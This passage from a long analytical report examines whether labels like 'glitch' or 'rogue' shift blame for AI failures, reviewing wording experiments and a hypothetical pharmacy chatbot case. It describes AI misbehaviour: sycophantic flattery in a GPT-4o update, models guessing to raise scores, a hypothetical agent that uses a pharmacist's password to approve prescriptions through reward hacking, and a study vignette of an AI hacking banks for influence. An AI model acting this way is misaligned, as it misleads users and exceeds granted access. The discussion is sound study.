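The more serious complication is that a model which guesses less may also answer fewer questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compared Argon with GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test, whose figures aren't comparable with those from the current one. Astra got 63 per cent of the questions right and answered 51 per cent of the rest wrongly. Argon got 50 per cent right and answered 15 per cent of the rest wrongly. In a hundred questions, Astra gave about 19 wrong answers and Argon seven or eight. With a penalty of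 1 for each wrong answer, they scored almost the same, at 43 and 42. With no penalty, Astra is clearly better. For questions about doses, where one wrong answer could outweigh many right ones, Argon looks like the safer model, and Marlow would be wrong to choose by accuracy alone.

The trade-off isn't fixed, though. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after publishing its explanation of why models guess and calling better grading a "straightforward fix", so the guessing should not have surprised the company. Perhaps it had other priorities, or perhaps the fix was harder than it sounded.

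OpenAI's own figures are much lower. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the company's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, then 2 per cent, then 4.2 per cent again. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the technical document behind the figure omitted the number of questions in the test. Both 4.2 and 51 per cent may be correct, since they come from different tests. But the developer decides which figure goes in the announcement, and a deployer who sees only the lower one would expect a much more reliable model.

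### A flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour usually called "sycophantic". OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

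OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The developer chooses the signals and how much each one counts. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

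The company then had several chances to notice. Its automated tests looked good, and a small number of users liked the new version in a trial, but some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it, but none of the tests before release measured it. OpenAI chose to release the update on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

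OpenAI also wrote in the post-mortem that it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, not to block releases. It promised to start treating such problems as reasons to hold a model back.

This is strong evidence of choice because OpenAI had little to gain by admitting it. Still, it is the company's own account, written within a week of the withdrawal. OpenAI calls its diagnosis of the training an "early assessment" and doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery went away, so its account of the cause is less certain than its account of the decision to release. If testers say that something feels slightly off before most releases, and most releases turn out fine, their warning was also weaker than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often that happens.

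OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was shorter and vaguer, though in it OpenAI admitted relying too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had criticized it as thin. He welcomed the longer second statement, compared it to a good report on a service outage, and called the incident "an AI personality bug", a phrase that doesn't mention the thumbs-up button.

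### How training for a score goes wrong

Guessing and flattery have a similar origin. A developer can't directly measure honesty or good advice, so it measures something close, such as right answers on a test or approval from users. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, which is mostly what the developer wanted but can also include guessing and flattery.

The same thing can produce acts that look more deliberate. Suppose Tessaly trains its pharmacy agent in a simulated pharmacy and scores it on how many prescriptions it clears. In a few of many thousands of runs, the agent comes across a pharmacist's password and approves the prescriptions itself. Those runs score well because the scoring program counts approvals without checking who gave them. Training makes that behaviour more likely, and months later the agent does it at Marlow. Nobody at Tessaly asked for this,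 but whoever wrote the scoring program could have made it deduct points for using another person's login.

The words "rogue" and "misaligned" don't indicate where the behaviour came from. An investigator would need Tessaly's training records to find the cause, and outsiders rarely have them. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even where the user wanted something else. But this is an impression from use, and it can't show which reward was responsible. The origin of an act also doesn't determine how dangerous it is. When OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the damage was real even though the incident centred on a cybersecurity benchmark.

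### Unintended, unforeseeable and unpreventable

Developers can reasonably reply that some error is unavoidable and that nobody can predict everything a model will do. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said, "We can't predict every issue."

The reply is partly right, but people often overstate it. A library guide from Illinois Tech, which lists Kalai and colleagues among its sources, says that hallucinations are now known to be inevitable. Kalai and colleagues say this only of base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. They point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. Even when no computer could answer a question in a reasonable time, such as what an encrypted message says, a model can decline to answer instead of stating a falsehood.

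OpenAI goes too far in the other direction when it says that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. A model can be wrong even when it is fairly sure. If its answers each have a 95 per cent chance of being right, about one in twenty will be wrong, and it can avoid those errors only by not giving such answers at all. Looking things up helps, but a search can fail or return a bad page. A general-purpose assistant that people want to use will therefore make some mistakes. Its developer can still choose how sure the model should be before it answers, and a deployer can choose what happens when it isn't sure enough.

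Calling a failure a "glitch" suggests that it was unintended, unforeseeable and unpreventable. But a firm can prove that a failure was unintended without proving that it was unforeseeable or unpreventable.

A result is **unintended** if nobody was aiming for it. The wrong dose, the flattery and the borrowed password were all unintended, and people seldom dispute this.

A failure is **unforeseeable** if a competent developer could not have predicted it, which depends a lot on how narrowly the failure is described. OpenAI could not have predicted what its updated model would say to a particular user on a Saturday in April. But it could foresee that a reward based on approval might favour agreeable answers, and its staff had discussed sycophancy. A failure may be unforeseeable the first time it happens anywhere, but after a developer has published a post-mortem, its competitors can't easily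 call a similar failure unforeseeable.

A failure is **unpreventable** if no reasonable step would have stopped it. An unforeseeable failure may still be preventable, because some precautions work against dangers that nobody has thought of. If Marlow's agent can't open old email, it can't find the pharmacist's password there, whether or not anyone imagined that it would look. Releasing an update to a few users a month before everyone else may also catch problems that nobody predicted. Conversely, a firm may foresee that one confident answer in twenty will be wrong but have no way of telling which.

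It is hard to say which precautions are reasonable, since a firm could prevent nearly any failure by releasing nothing. If Marlow's chatbot had declined every dosing question, it would not have given this customer the wrong figure, but another customer might have guessed her own dose at night with no pharmacist to call. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would depend on the harm it could do, which varies with the use and the user. Tessaly can't know all of that when it trains a general model. Marlow knows that its customers will take medicine based on the chatbot's answers, so it is better placed to require high confidence before the chatbot answers and to send all other questions to a pharmacist. Whether Marlow should have done so depends on the drawbacks of that approach and how many errors it would have prevented. Courts weigh similar factors when they consider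 whether a product could have had a safer design.

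## Experiments that change only the wording

Most people learn about an AI failure from a few sentences in a news story, and critics of labels like "glitch" think the wording affects whom readers blame. Researchers have tested this by changing only the words in stories about restaurant fires, traffic deaths and, more recently, AI.

### A toppled candle

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, told 236 Stanford students about a Mrs. Smith who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. About half read that "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth", and the rest that "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". The two stories used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives and ended with the same damage. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who read the first version rated Mrs. Smith's blame at 4.83 on average, compared with 4.01 for the second. Those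 who read the first version also wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage bill, $935 compared with $689.

In a second study, 179 other students learned how an independent panel had rated Mrs. Smith's blame before they decided what she should pay. Students who heard that the panel gave her 7 out of 8 charged her about $549 more than students who heard 1 out of 8. The wording had a much smaller effect, $153, but it still changed the amount even though students had already heard the panel's rating.

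The third study used an incident at the 2004 Super Bowl, when Justin Timberlake pulled away part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast on live television. He later called it a "wardrobe malfunction". Fausey and Boroditsky compared "tore part of the bodice" with "part of the bodice tore", and asked 589 people online to divide the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake's share was 39 per cent with the first wording and 30 with the second, while the share for chance rose from 34 to 43. The difference remained when people watched a video of the moment. The study did not test the phrase "wardrobe malfunction" itself.

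That is roughly what critics expect of a glitch label. When the sentence leaves out the person, people put some of the blame on bad luck. But the wording did not change how much people thought the broadcaster, CBS, should pay. Neither version mentioned CBS, which was in the background of the event, much like the developer of a pharmacy's chatbot. The CBS result is weak evidence, though, since more than half of all the answers about fines were zero, probably because the question mentioned that a court had dismissed the real fine.

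*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two candle studies with a large American sample and got the same results. With Croatian students, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on the fine. Posavec's *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame* extended the Croatian work to more kinds of accident. The wording changed blame in only some of the stories and the penalty in none. The effect looks real for English readers and this fire, but it may not hold for every language or accident.

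It is also unclear why this happens. Fausey and Boroditsky looked at trial records from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 and found that 77 per cent of cases with the phrase "burned it" ended in a guilty verdict, against 57 per cent of cases with "it burned". The wording may have swayed the juries, or witnesses may have chosen "burned it" for people who really had set fires. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* supports the second possibility. People who watched an event and thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to describe it with a verb that made the person the doer.

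Readers probably know this about writers, at least tacitly. Someone who reads "she toppled the candle" may infer that the writer thinks Mrs. Smith was careless, and blame her more for that reason. If so, the two groups in the experiment had the same facts about the fire but different clues about the writer's opinion. Similarly, a reader may take "glitch" as a sign that a reporter looked into the overdose at Marlow and found no negligence. That is a sensible guess, but it will be wrong if the reporter copied the word from Marlow's press release.

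### A car hits a pedestrian

Crash reports are closer to the AI case because they involve a machine. The subject of "A car hit a pedestrian" is the car when it should be the driver, much as the subject of "the chatbot told her to take eight grams" is the chatbot when it should be the pharmacy. Hannigan (2021) points out in *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes* that nobody says a hammer hit a person.

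Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019), in *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, gave 999 people one of three versions of a crash story. The first focused on the pedestrian, the second focused on the driver, and the third added context about crashes in general. Readers of the second version blamed the driver more than readers of the first did. BikePGH's *From Victim Blaming to Solutions Media Tip Sheet* (2023), a guide for journalists that draws on the experiment, reports that blame on the victim fell by 30 per cent. Adding the context shifted a little blame from the driver to "other" factors, according to an excerpt from the paper in Streetsblog California's *Hey, Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019).

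In a German version of the experiment, described in *Language Matters*, von Schneidemesser and Caviola asked 1,537 people to divide responsibility for a pedestrian's death between the pedestrian, the driver and anything else. The first version of the news report followed the usual style of German newspapers. It used the word "accident", and its headline said that a car had struck a pedestrian. The second version used "collision" and said that a driver had struck him. With this change, the driver's share of responsibility rose from 43.5 to 48.1 per cent, and the pedestrian's fell from 48.9 to 44.4.

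In the third version, the driver's share was 54.8 per cent and the pedestrian's was 33.2. But this version also described the street, mentioned earlier deaths, and left out the driver's excuse of not having seen the man. These changes in information moved the pedestrian's share by 11 points, while the change in style moved it by 4.5. The same might well be true of the Marlow story, since readers learn far more from the known error rate than from the choice between "glitch" and "error".

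The two men's scores had to add up to a shared total, so independent ratings might have shown smaller changes, or a change for only one of them. The second version also changed several things at once, including the noun, the verbs and the mention of a driver, so these results don't show which change mattered. On the noun alone, von Schneidemesser and Caviola cite older research on the English word "accident", which suggests that the word has less effect on whether readers think a crash was preventable than style guides assume. "Accident" is more like "glitch" than any verb is, so this counts somewhat against the critics. But "accident" is also a very familiar word, and a newer one might have more effect.

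### "Dr. A.I. made an error"

In the candle story, the woman received more blame when the wording made her the doer of the verb. Agentive wording about an AI makes the machine the doer, and critics worry that this benefits the firm. Such wording could plausibly increase blame even for things without minds. In earlier research on health messages, readers assigned more responsibility to radon gas when the text made the gas the doer.

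Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether wording changes how much responsibility people assign to an AI and to its creators. In both versions of their story, "Dr. A.I.", a language model from a company called Health A.I., recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people who followed the advice ended up in hospital, and one died.

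| Part of the story | Agentive wording | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | Dr. A.I. attracted attention after the company released it | The company attracted attention after creating Dr. A.I. |
| The purpose | Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" advice from what it knew about users | It "was designed to provide" advice from the company's data about users |
| The failure | Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure | The recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." |

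Petersen and Almor recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes and kept the 122 who finished and could recall the story. Each student rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, on separate scales from 1 to 100, and then how much experience they had with AI. Most reported little experience; the median rating was 10 and the most common was 0.

The average scores differed little between the two wordings. The company scored 72.1 under agentive wording and 69.3 under the other, a small difference in the opposite direction from the critics' prediction. The AI scored 49.9 and 49.1, and the patients 42.8 and 42.1. Yet Petersen and Almor conclude that agentive wording made students hold the company less responsible.

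They base this on a regression, a model that estimates how several factors affect an outcome at the same time. It included the wording, the student's experience with AI, and an interaction between the two, which lets the effect of the wording vary with experience. In such a model, the figure for wording usually describes the gap at one level of experience, not the average gap across all students. Petersen and Almor report a *z* of −2.01 for this figure, meaning the estimate is about two standard errors below zero. If wording made no difference, chance would produce a result at least that far from zero about 4 times in 100.

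A statistical model can show a reduction in blame even when average blame rises. Suppose half the students are new to AI. They rate the company's blame at 65 under agentive wording and 71 under the other wording, while the remaining students rate it at 79 and 67, respectively. The averages are then 72 and 69, so agentive wording looks slightly worse for the company, although it lowered the newcomers' ratings by six points.

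But Petersen and Almor write that agentive wording lowered the company's rating at every level of experience, and more so among students with more experience. If that were so, the average should normally have fallen too. A difference in experience between the two groups could in principle have hidden the fall, but experience had almost no correlation with how students rated the company.

The signs of the coefficients don't fit the description either. In the models for both the AI and the company, the coefficient for wording is negative and its interaction with experience is positive. For the AI, Petersen and Almor take this to mean that agentive wording led students with little experience to hold it more responsible, and that the effect reversed among the others. If they coded the wording the same way for the company, agentive wording raised the company's responsibility among inexperienced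 students and lowered it only among experienced ones. That would agree with the averages, since most of the students were inexperienced. If they used the opposite coding, agentive wording lowered the company's responsibility among inexperienced students, and the reduction shrank as experience grew. Neither coding gives a reduction for all students. The data are public, so another researcher could settle this by rerunning the model.

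For now, the result is weak evidence that agentive wording protects firms, but the averages don't show that it doesn't. With about 60 students in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 11 or 12 points in the company's rating but would often have missed a smaller one. The story was also a mild test, because both versions named Health A.I. and ended with the families preparing to sue it, so no reader could overlook the company. A headline such as "Rogue AI doctor kills patient" would make the company much easier to overlook.

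The clearest finding in the study concerns students' experience with AI rather than wording. The quarter of students with the least experience gave Dr. A.I. an average blame rating of 60, and the quarter with the most gave it 34. The same two groups gave the company 70 and 66. Students who blamed the AI more did not blame the company less, at least when they could rate each separately. This is only a correlation, but it does not fit well with the idea that the AI and the company share a fixed amount of blame.

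Petersen's follow-up, *The Effects of Anthropomorphic Linguistic Framing on the Online Sentence Processing*, tracked readers' eye movements. Its abstract reports the same two conclusions: anthropomorphic wording led inexperienced readers to assign more responsibility to the AI and all readers to assign less to the company. The abstract gives no sample size or figures and doesn't make clear whether the judgments about the company came from new participants, so it adds little evidence until those details are available.

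### An artist and a technologist

Wording may affect the firm that uses an AI differently from the firm that makes it. In 2018 Christie's sold for $432,500 a portrait that an art collective had produced with an AI system, and both the collective and the auction house described the AI as the creator. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) wrote two versions of a similar story. One described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other described it as something like an artist itself.

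Readers of the second version gave less responsibility to the artist who had used the AI, and more to both the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. The pattern was much the same whether the picture had sold at a prestigious auction house or had drawn a fine for violating copyright. When readers divided $400,000 in proceeds or fines among the people involved, those who had read the second version also assigned less to the artist and more to the technologist.

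In the overdose at Marlow, the pharmacy deployed the AI and corresponds to the artist, while Tessaly developed it and corresponds to the technologist. If the result carried over, describing the AI as autonomous would reduce the blame on the pharmacy and increase the blame on Tessaly. A survey that asked only about "the company" would miss this, because the two changes could cancel out. The result may not carry over, though, because customers expect a pharmacy to get doses right whatever software it uses, and nobody has such expectations of an artist.

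The experiment also changed more than grammar. Readers told that an artist used a tool and readers told that an AI artist made the picture may form different ideas about how much work the human did. Experiments that vary how much of a mind or how much autonomy a machine seems to have change even more than this, and they test beliefs about the machine more than the effect of wording.

### Eight pages of "the model thinks"

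The largest study of wording and responsibility for AI found no sign that human-like language protects firms. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products, into anthropomorphic and plain versions. The anthropomorphic version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to the mechanisms behind them. Each participant read seven or eight pages in one style and had to pass a comprehension test. The final sample was 815 Americans without a background in computing, 97 of whom read a different text described below.

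Before and after reading, participants considered short cases of harm, such as a restaurant chatbot that gives a customer wrong information about allergies. They ranked the user, "the developer or deployer" and the AI system from most to least responsible, with no ties. The developer or deployer's average rank, on a scale from 1 to 3, changed by at most about 0.05 in any group.

A small change could still reflect a weak study. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

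BF₀₁ = probability of the data if wording has no effect ÷ probability of the data if it has one

A Bayes factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis. By the convention that Hou and colleagues follow, values between a third and 3 are inconclusive, values above 3 are moderate evidence for no effect, and values above 10 are strong evidence. Unlike an ordinary significance test, which can reject the hypothesis of no effect but can't support it, a Bayes factor can distinguish a real absence of effect from a study that was too small to find one.

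For the developer or deployer's responsibility, the Bayes factor was 6.36 with both technologies combined, meaning the data were about six times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should end up about 86 per cent sure that the wording made no difference (6.36 ÷ 7.36). The Bayes factor was 4.91 for language models alone and 3.63 for recommendation systems alone. The data also favoured no effect of wording on the AI system's own rank, with a combined Bayes factor of 7.32.

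The answer depends on how large an effect is assumed, because the hypothesis that there is an effect yields no predictions without a range of likely sizes. Hou and colleagues assumed a bell curve of effects centred on zero, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a rank, which is equivalent to the firm dropping one place in one ranking out of four. When they halved the width, and so allowed mainly for smaller effects, the figures for the two technologies fell to 2.60 and 1.95, both inconclusive. The study is therefore decent evidence against a shift of a quarter of a rank, but provides little evidence about a shift of one place in one ranking out of twenty. A difference that small could still matter if millions of people read the same story.

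There are larger reasons to be cautious about applying the result to labels such as "glitch." The articles explained how the technology works and reported no accident. The cases of harm came afterwards, in the same words for everyone. So Hou and colleagues tested whether general talk of models that think and decide changes later judgments about unrelated harms. A news story that calls a particular failure a glitch is much more direct, because it labels the failure that readers are judging.

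The ranking could also miss large changes in blame. Suppose a reader's blame for a firm fell from 90 to 60 out of 100, while the user stayed at 95 and the AI at 20. The firm would rank second both times. And because developer and deployer formed a single option, the ranking couldn't have detected a shift from one to the other like the one in the art experiment.

Hou and colleagues checked that a text could change people's minds in one sitting. The remaining 97 participants read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including one about a model that threatened to expose an executive's affair. Afterwards, they had a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less faith in safety testing. But how responsible they held developers and deployers did not change here either (BF₀₁ = 3.27).

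The ranking question may be too insensitive to register any change, in which case the null result for wording is weaker evidence than it looks. Or people's views about who is responsible for AI harms may be fairly stable, so that even alarming stories about machines that deceive and blackmail don't lead them to excuse the firms. That would count against the fear that calling an AI "rogue" protects developers from blame. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A text describing a developer that ignored its own testers' warnings would have been a better check, because it should raise the developer's rank if any text could.

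### Trust before anything goes wrong

Critics also argue that human-like words help firms sell a product by making people trust it too much. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people eight pairs of invented products, including two drones, two tutors and two health apps. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, was described in anthropomorphic terms and the other in plain terms. People then said which product they would be more likely to trust, or which would give better results.

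Overall, the style made no detectable difference. When people thought of themselves as users, they chose the anthropomorphic description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times. They did prefer the anthropomorphic descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants. They preferred the plain descriptions of drones in the first of two rounds, but that preference disappeared in the second, when the researchers used a different kind of human-like language for each pair.

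Participants' comments help explain why style mattered so little. Many disliked both products and picked the one that could do less damage. One would sooner trust an AI "to transport goods than people". They were thinking about what the product did, and small changes in wording didn't change that. A forced choice between two products can't show whether human-like language raised or lowered trust in both. The experiment also involved no harm and no question about blame. But it does weaken the assumption that anthropomorphic language reliably makes people more trusting, and part of the case against the labels rests on that assumption.

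### The test that would settle it

None of these experiments tests "glitch", "hallucination", "malfunction" or "rogue". The Super Bowl study involved a "malfunction" but left the word out of both versions, and Hou and colleagues only mention the criticism of "hallucination". The claim that these labels shift blame from developers therefore rests on analogy with other kinds of wording. The analogy is stronger for "glitch", since the candle and Super Bowl studies show that leaving out the doer can lower blame on a person. For "rogue", the studies of agentive wording found conflicting effects on blame for the firm.

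A direct test would not be difficult. Readers would see a short news report of the overdose at Marlow, identical except for one phrase.

| Version | Sentence | What critics should expect, compared with the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "The chatbot gave her twice the safe dose." | |
| Glitch | "A glitch led the chatbot to give her twice the safe dose." | Less blame on both firms and on the chatbot |
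| Malfunction | "The chatbot malfunctioned and gave her twice the safe dose." | Less blame on both firms |
| Hallucination | "The chatbot hallucinated and gave her twice the safe dose." | Less blame on both firms |

Testing "rogue" would take a different story, because the word doesn't fit the overdose and readers might reject it. The story of the agent that logs in with the pharmacist's password would work. One group would read that the agent "went rogue and approved the prescriptions", and another would read only that it approved them without permission. A version with "glitch" could also test whether people accept that word for an act that looks deliberate.

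Readers would first say what happened, whether anyone could have prevented it, and whether Marlow knew of the danger. Then they would rate the blame due to Marlow, Tessaly, the chatbot and the customer on separate scales. Another group would instead divide 100 points of blame among the four. If a label lowered Marlow's share of the points but not its separate rating, the apparent shift in blame would come from making readers divide a fixed total.

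The test should vary two other things. Half of the reports would name Marlow and Tessaly, and the rest would mention only "a pharmacy's chatbot". Half would also disclose the 2 per cent error rate and that both firms knew of it. If "glitch" lowered blame only among readers who weren't told these facts, a reporter could undo its effect by adding a sentence that disclosed them. If it lowered blame even among readers who were told, the critics would have a stronger case for dropping the word.

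The number of readers needed depends on the smallest difference the study needs to detect. A common rule of thumb is that an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference requires 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² people per version. Ratings of the company in the Dr. A.I. study had a standard deviation of about 23 points. To detect a difference of 5 points, each version would need about 340 readers, or nearly 1,400 for the four versions in the table. That is more than ten times as many as Petersen and Almor had, but fewer than took part in the German crash study. Since the Croatian results varied from one accident to another, researchers should repeat the test with several kinds of harm before drawing conclusions about the words in general.

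## Experiments on machine autonomy and on company explanations

Critics worry mostly that readers will come to believe a machine acted on its own or a failure was an accident. A single word in a news story may have little effect, but researchers can produce these beliefs more directly. They describe a machine that plans and decides, or include a company's explanation, and then ask who is to blame. These experiments can show whether blame would shift if readers believed what a label implies, but not whether the label itself shifts blame, because they change the facts of the story along with its wording.

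### An AI with a dog

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether people excuse a company when its AI seems to have a mind. The data were collected in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In one experiment, 163 people read about either an AI that put high-status people first in line for COVID-19 vaccines or one that hid important news from the public. Some read about a plain program, while others read about an AI with a personality, such as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who enjoyed hiking, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. Participants rated how much the AI, its programmers, the company and the government were at fault, each on a separate scale from 1 to 7.

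In another experiment, 101 people read about a video service whose AI had shown violent cartoons to a three-year-old. Some also read that the AI was called Tony, played the guitar and could "make intentional decisions". This time the participants divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company, the company's AI management team and the government.

| How people assigned blame | AI, plain | AI, with personality | Company, plain AI | Company, AI with personality |
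|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ratings, 1 to 7 | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.63 | 6.04 |
| Shares of 100 per cent | 5.8 | 10.2 | 29.5 | 23.2 |

The AI with a personality received more blame in both experiments. The company's share of the blame fell by six points when people divided a total among the parties. When they judged each party separately, the company's blame rating rose slightly, but the rise could easily be due to chance (*p* = .08).

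The fall could also be chance. Joo reports a *p*-value of .045 from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about .09. A one-tailed test is hard to justify here because Joo had not predicted which of four parties would benefit. The programmer's share of the blame rose by nearly three points. The combined share of the company, its AI team and the programmer fell by about four points, from 83 to 79, so most of the blame stayed with the people behind the AI.

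Even detailed descriptions, including Tay's hobbies and Tony's guitar, raised people's ratings of the AI's mind by less than one point on a seven-point scale. The word "rogue" in a headline would presumably have a smaller effect.

### The same opinions on two measures

Joo advises caution because the results depended on how people recorded their blame. A worked example shows why they might. Suppose a reader hears about the agent at Marlow that found a pharmacist's password and approved the prescriptions itself. She rates each party from 0 to 100. A second reader has the same opinion of all the people involved, but his version of the story calls the agent "rogue", and he blames the agent much more. If each of them then has to divide 100 per cent, and does it in proportion to the ratings, the shares come out like this:

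| Party | Rating, plain story | Rating, "rogue" story | Share, plain story | Share, "rogue" story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow | 80 | 80 | 40% | 33% |
| Tessaly | 60 | 60 | 30% | 25% |
| The agent | 20 | 60 | 10% | 25% |
| The pharmacist | 40 | 40 | 20% | 17% |
| Total | 200 | 240 | 100% | 100% |

A researcher who used the ratings would report that the word "rogue" did not reduce the blame on Marlow, while one who used the shares would report that it reduced Marlow's share of the blame by seven percentage points. Even if the second reader were angrier with Marlow than the first and raised its rating to 95, its share would be only 37 per cent. To keep the share at 40 per cent, he would have to rate Marlow at 107, which the scale doesn't allow.

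Joo's own figures show the same effect on a smaller scale. If a rating of 1 ("not at all") counts as zero and the average ratings from the vaccine and news stories are converted into shares, the company's share drops from 31.3 to 30.7 per cent, although its rating went up. That drop is about half a point, whereas people in the video experiment took six points off the company. Converting ratings into shares can explain why the two measures moved in opposite directions, but not the size of the gap. The different stories, or chance, would have to explain the rest.

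Independent ratings are the better measure of whether readers think less badly of Marlow. Shares are useful when people have to divide responsibility, as a jury does when it splits the fault for an injury. Anyone who claims that a label "shifts blame" should specify which measure they mean.

### What a correlation can show

Mello and colleagues present striking evidence that making a machine more human-like shifts blame away from its maker. In their first study, 309 people talked to a chatbot, and those whose version used more human-like language trusted it more. This differs from what Inie and colleagues found with product descriptions, perhaps because people in a conversation experience the style for themselves. In the second study, 430 people read six descriptions of a home assistant's good and bad actions. People blamed the more human-like assistant more. Those who held the AI more responsible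 also held the company less responsible, with a correlation of −0.68.

That correlation is strong. Its square is 0.46, so blame for the AI accounts for nearly half the variation in blame for the company. But it compares one person with another, and testing whether human-like design deflects blame requires comparing versions of the assistant. If the human-like version added ten points to everyone's blame for the AI and left their blame for the company unchanged, it would deflect no blame from the company, yet the correlation within each version would stay the same. The correlation may arise because some people see a machine as a product and blame its maker, while others see it as something closer to an employee and blame the machine itself.

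In their abstract, Mello and colleagues report that human-like design raised blame on the AI, but they don't report a matching fall in blame on the company. The company's average rating for each version of the assistant would settle whether blame shifted from the company to the AI.

The measure matters here too. The abstract describes the answers as ratings without specifying whether they had to add up to a fixed total. If they did, part of the −0.68 is arithmetic. When *k* parties divide a fixed total, and their shares vary equally and are related to one another in the same way, the correlation between any two of them is:

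*r* = −1 ÷ (*k* − 1)

The baseline correlation is −0.5 for three parties and −0.33 for four, even if respondents are not shifting blame between any particular pair. Real data can differ greatly from this baseline. Joo also ran a survey in which 180 people divided responsibility among an AI, a programmer, a company and the government. The correlation was −0.44 between the AI's and the company's shares, and −0.62 between the programmer's and the government's, although nobody has suggested that programmers use the government to deflect blame.

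People sometimes shift blame between a human and a machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and war in which a person and an autonomous machine each contributed to the harm. In the last of their three studies, blaming one reduced people's blame for the other, regardless of which was the machine. Otherwise, people mostly blamed whoever had broken a rule. But the person and the machine in these stories acted separately, like two drivers who collide, whereas a developer made the machine that did the harm.

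### Adding the developer to the story

Carro and Lagnado looked at developers directly, using independent ratings from 0 to 100. In their basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money and the AI chooses to hack bank accounts. In a more extreme version, the AI decides by itself that money would increase its influence over society, and then robs the banks. The AI chose the crime in both stories, and its desire for influence hardly changed the average blame people gave to it (73 and 74) or to the user (49 and 50).

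The researchers then added the developer to the scenario. In one version, the developer knew from tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors, and a user ordered the hack. In the other, the developer skipped the tests, and the AI chose the hack by itself.

| Average blame | User ordered the hack, developer ignored its tests | AI chose the hack, developer ran no tests |
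|---|---|---|
| AI system | 49 | 68 |
| Developer | 78 | 82 |

The AI received 19 more points of blame when it chose the crime, and the developer's blame did not fall. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that a machine's autonomy excuses the firm behind it. It isn't conclusive, because the developer's conduct changed along with the AI's. If people think skipping tests is worse than ignoring them, that difference could have hidden a fall in the developer's blame.

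Adding the developer made people blame the user less, especially when the AI had chosen the crime, but it barely changed how much they blamed the AI. People were shifting blame between the two human parties. For Marlow, this suggests that pointing to Tessaly's failures could help the pharmacy more than blaming a rogue agent.

Blame can still shift between people and machines when participants rate each one independently. In a further study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a software tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his blame dropped from 50 to 28, although participants weren't asked to divide a total. Perhaps he looked like a smaller part of a longer chain. A firm that describes its product as separate components might benefit in the same way, but this study didn't include a developer.

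All the participants who judged the developer knew what it had done wrong, which readers of a short news story about a rogue AI usually don't. The results suggest that people won't forgive a careless developer just because its machine acted independently, but they don't show whom people blame when a news story doesn't mention the carelessness.

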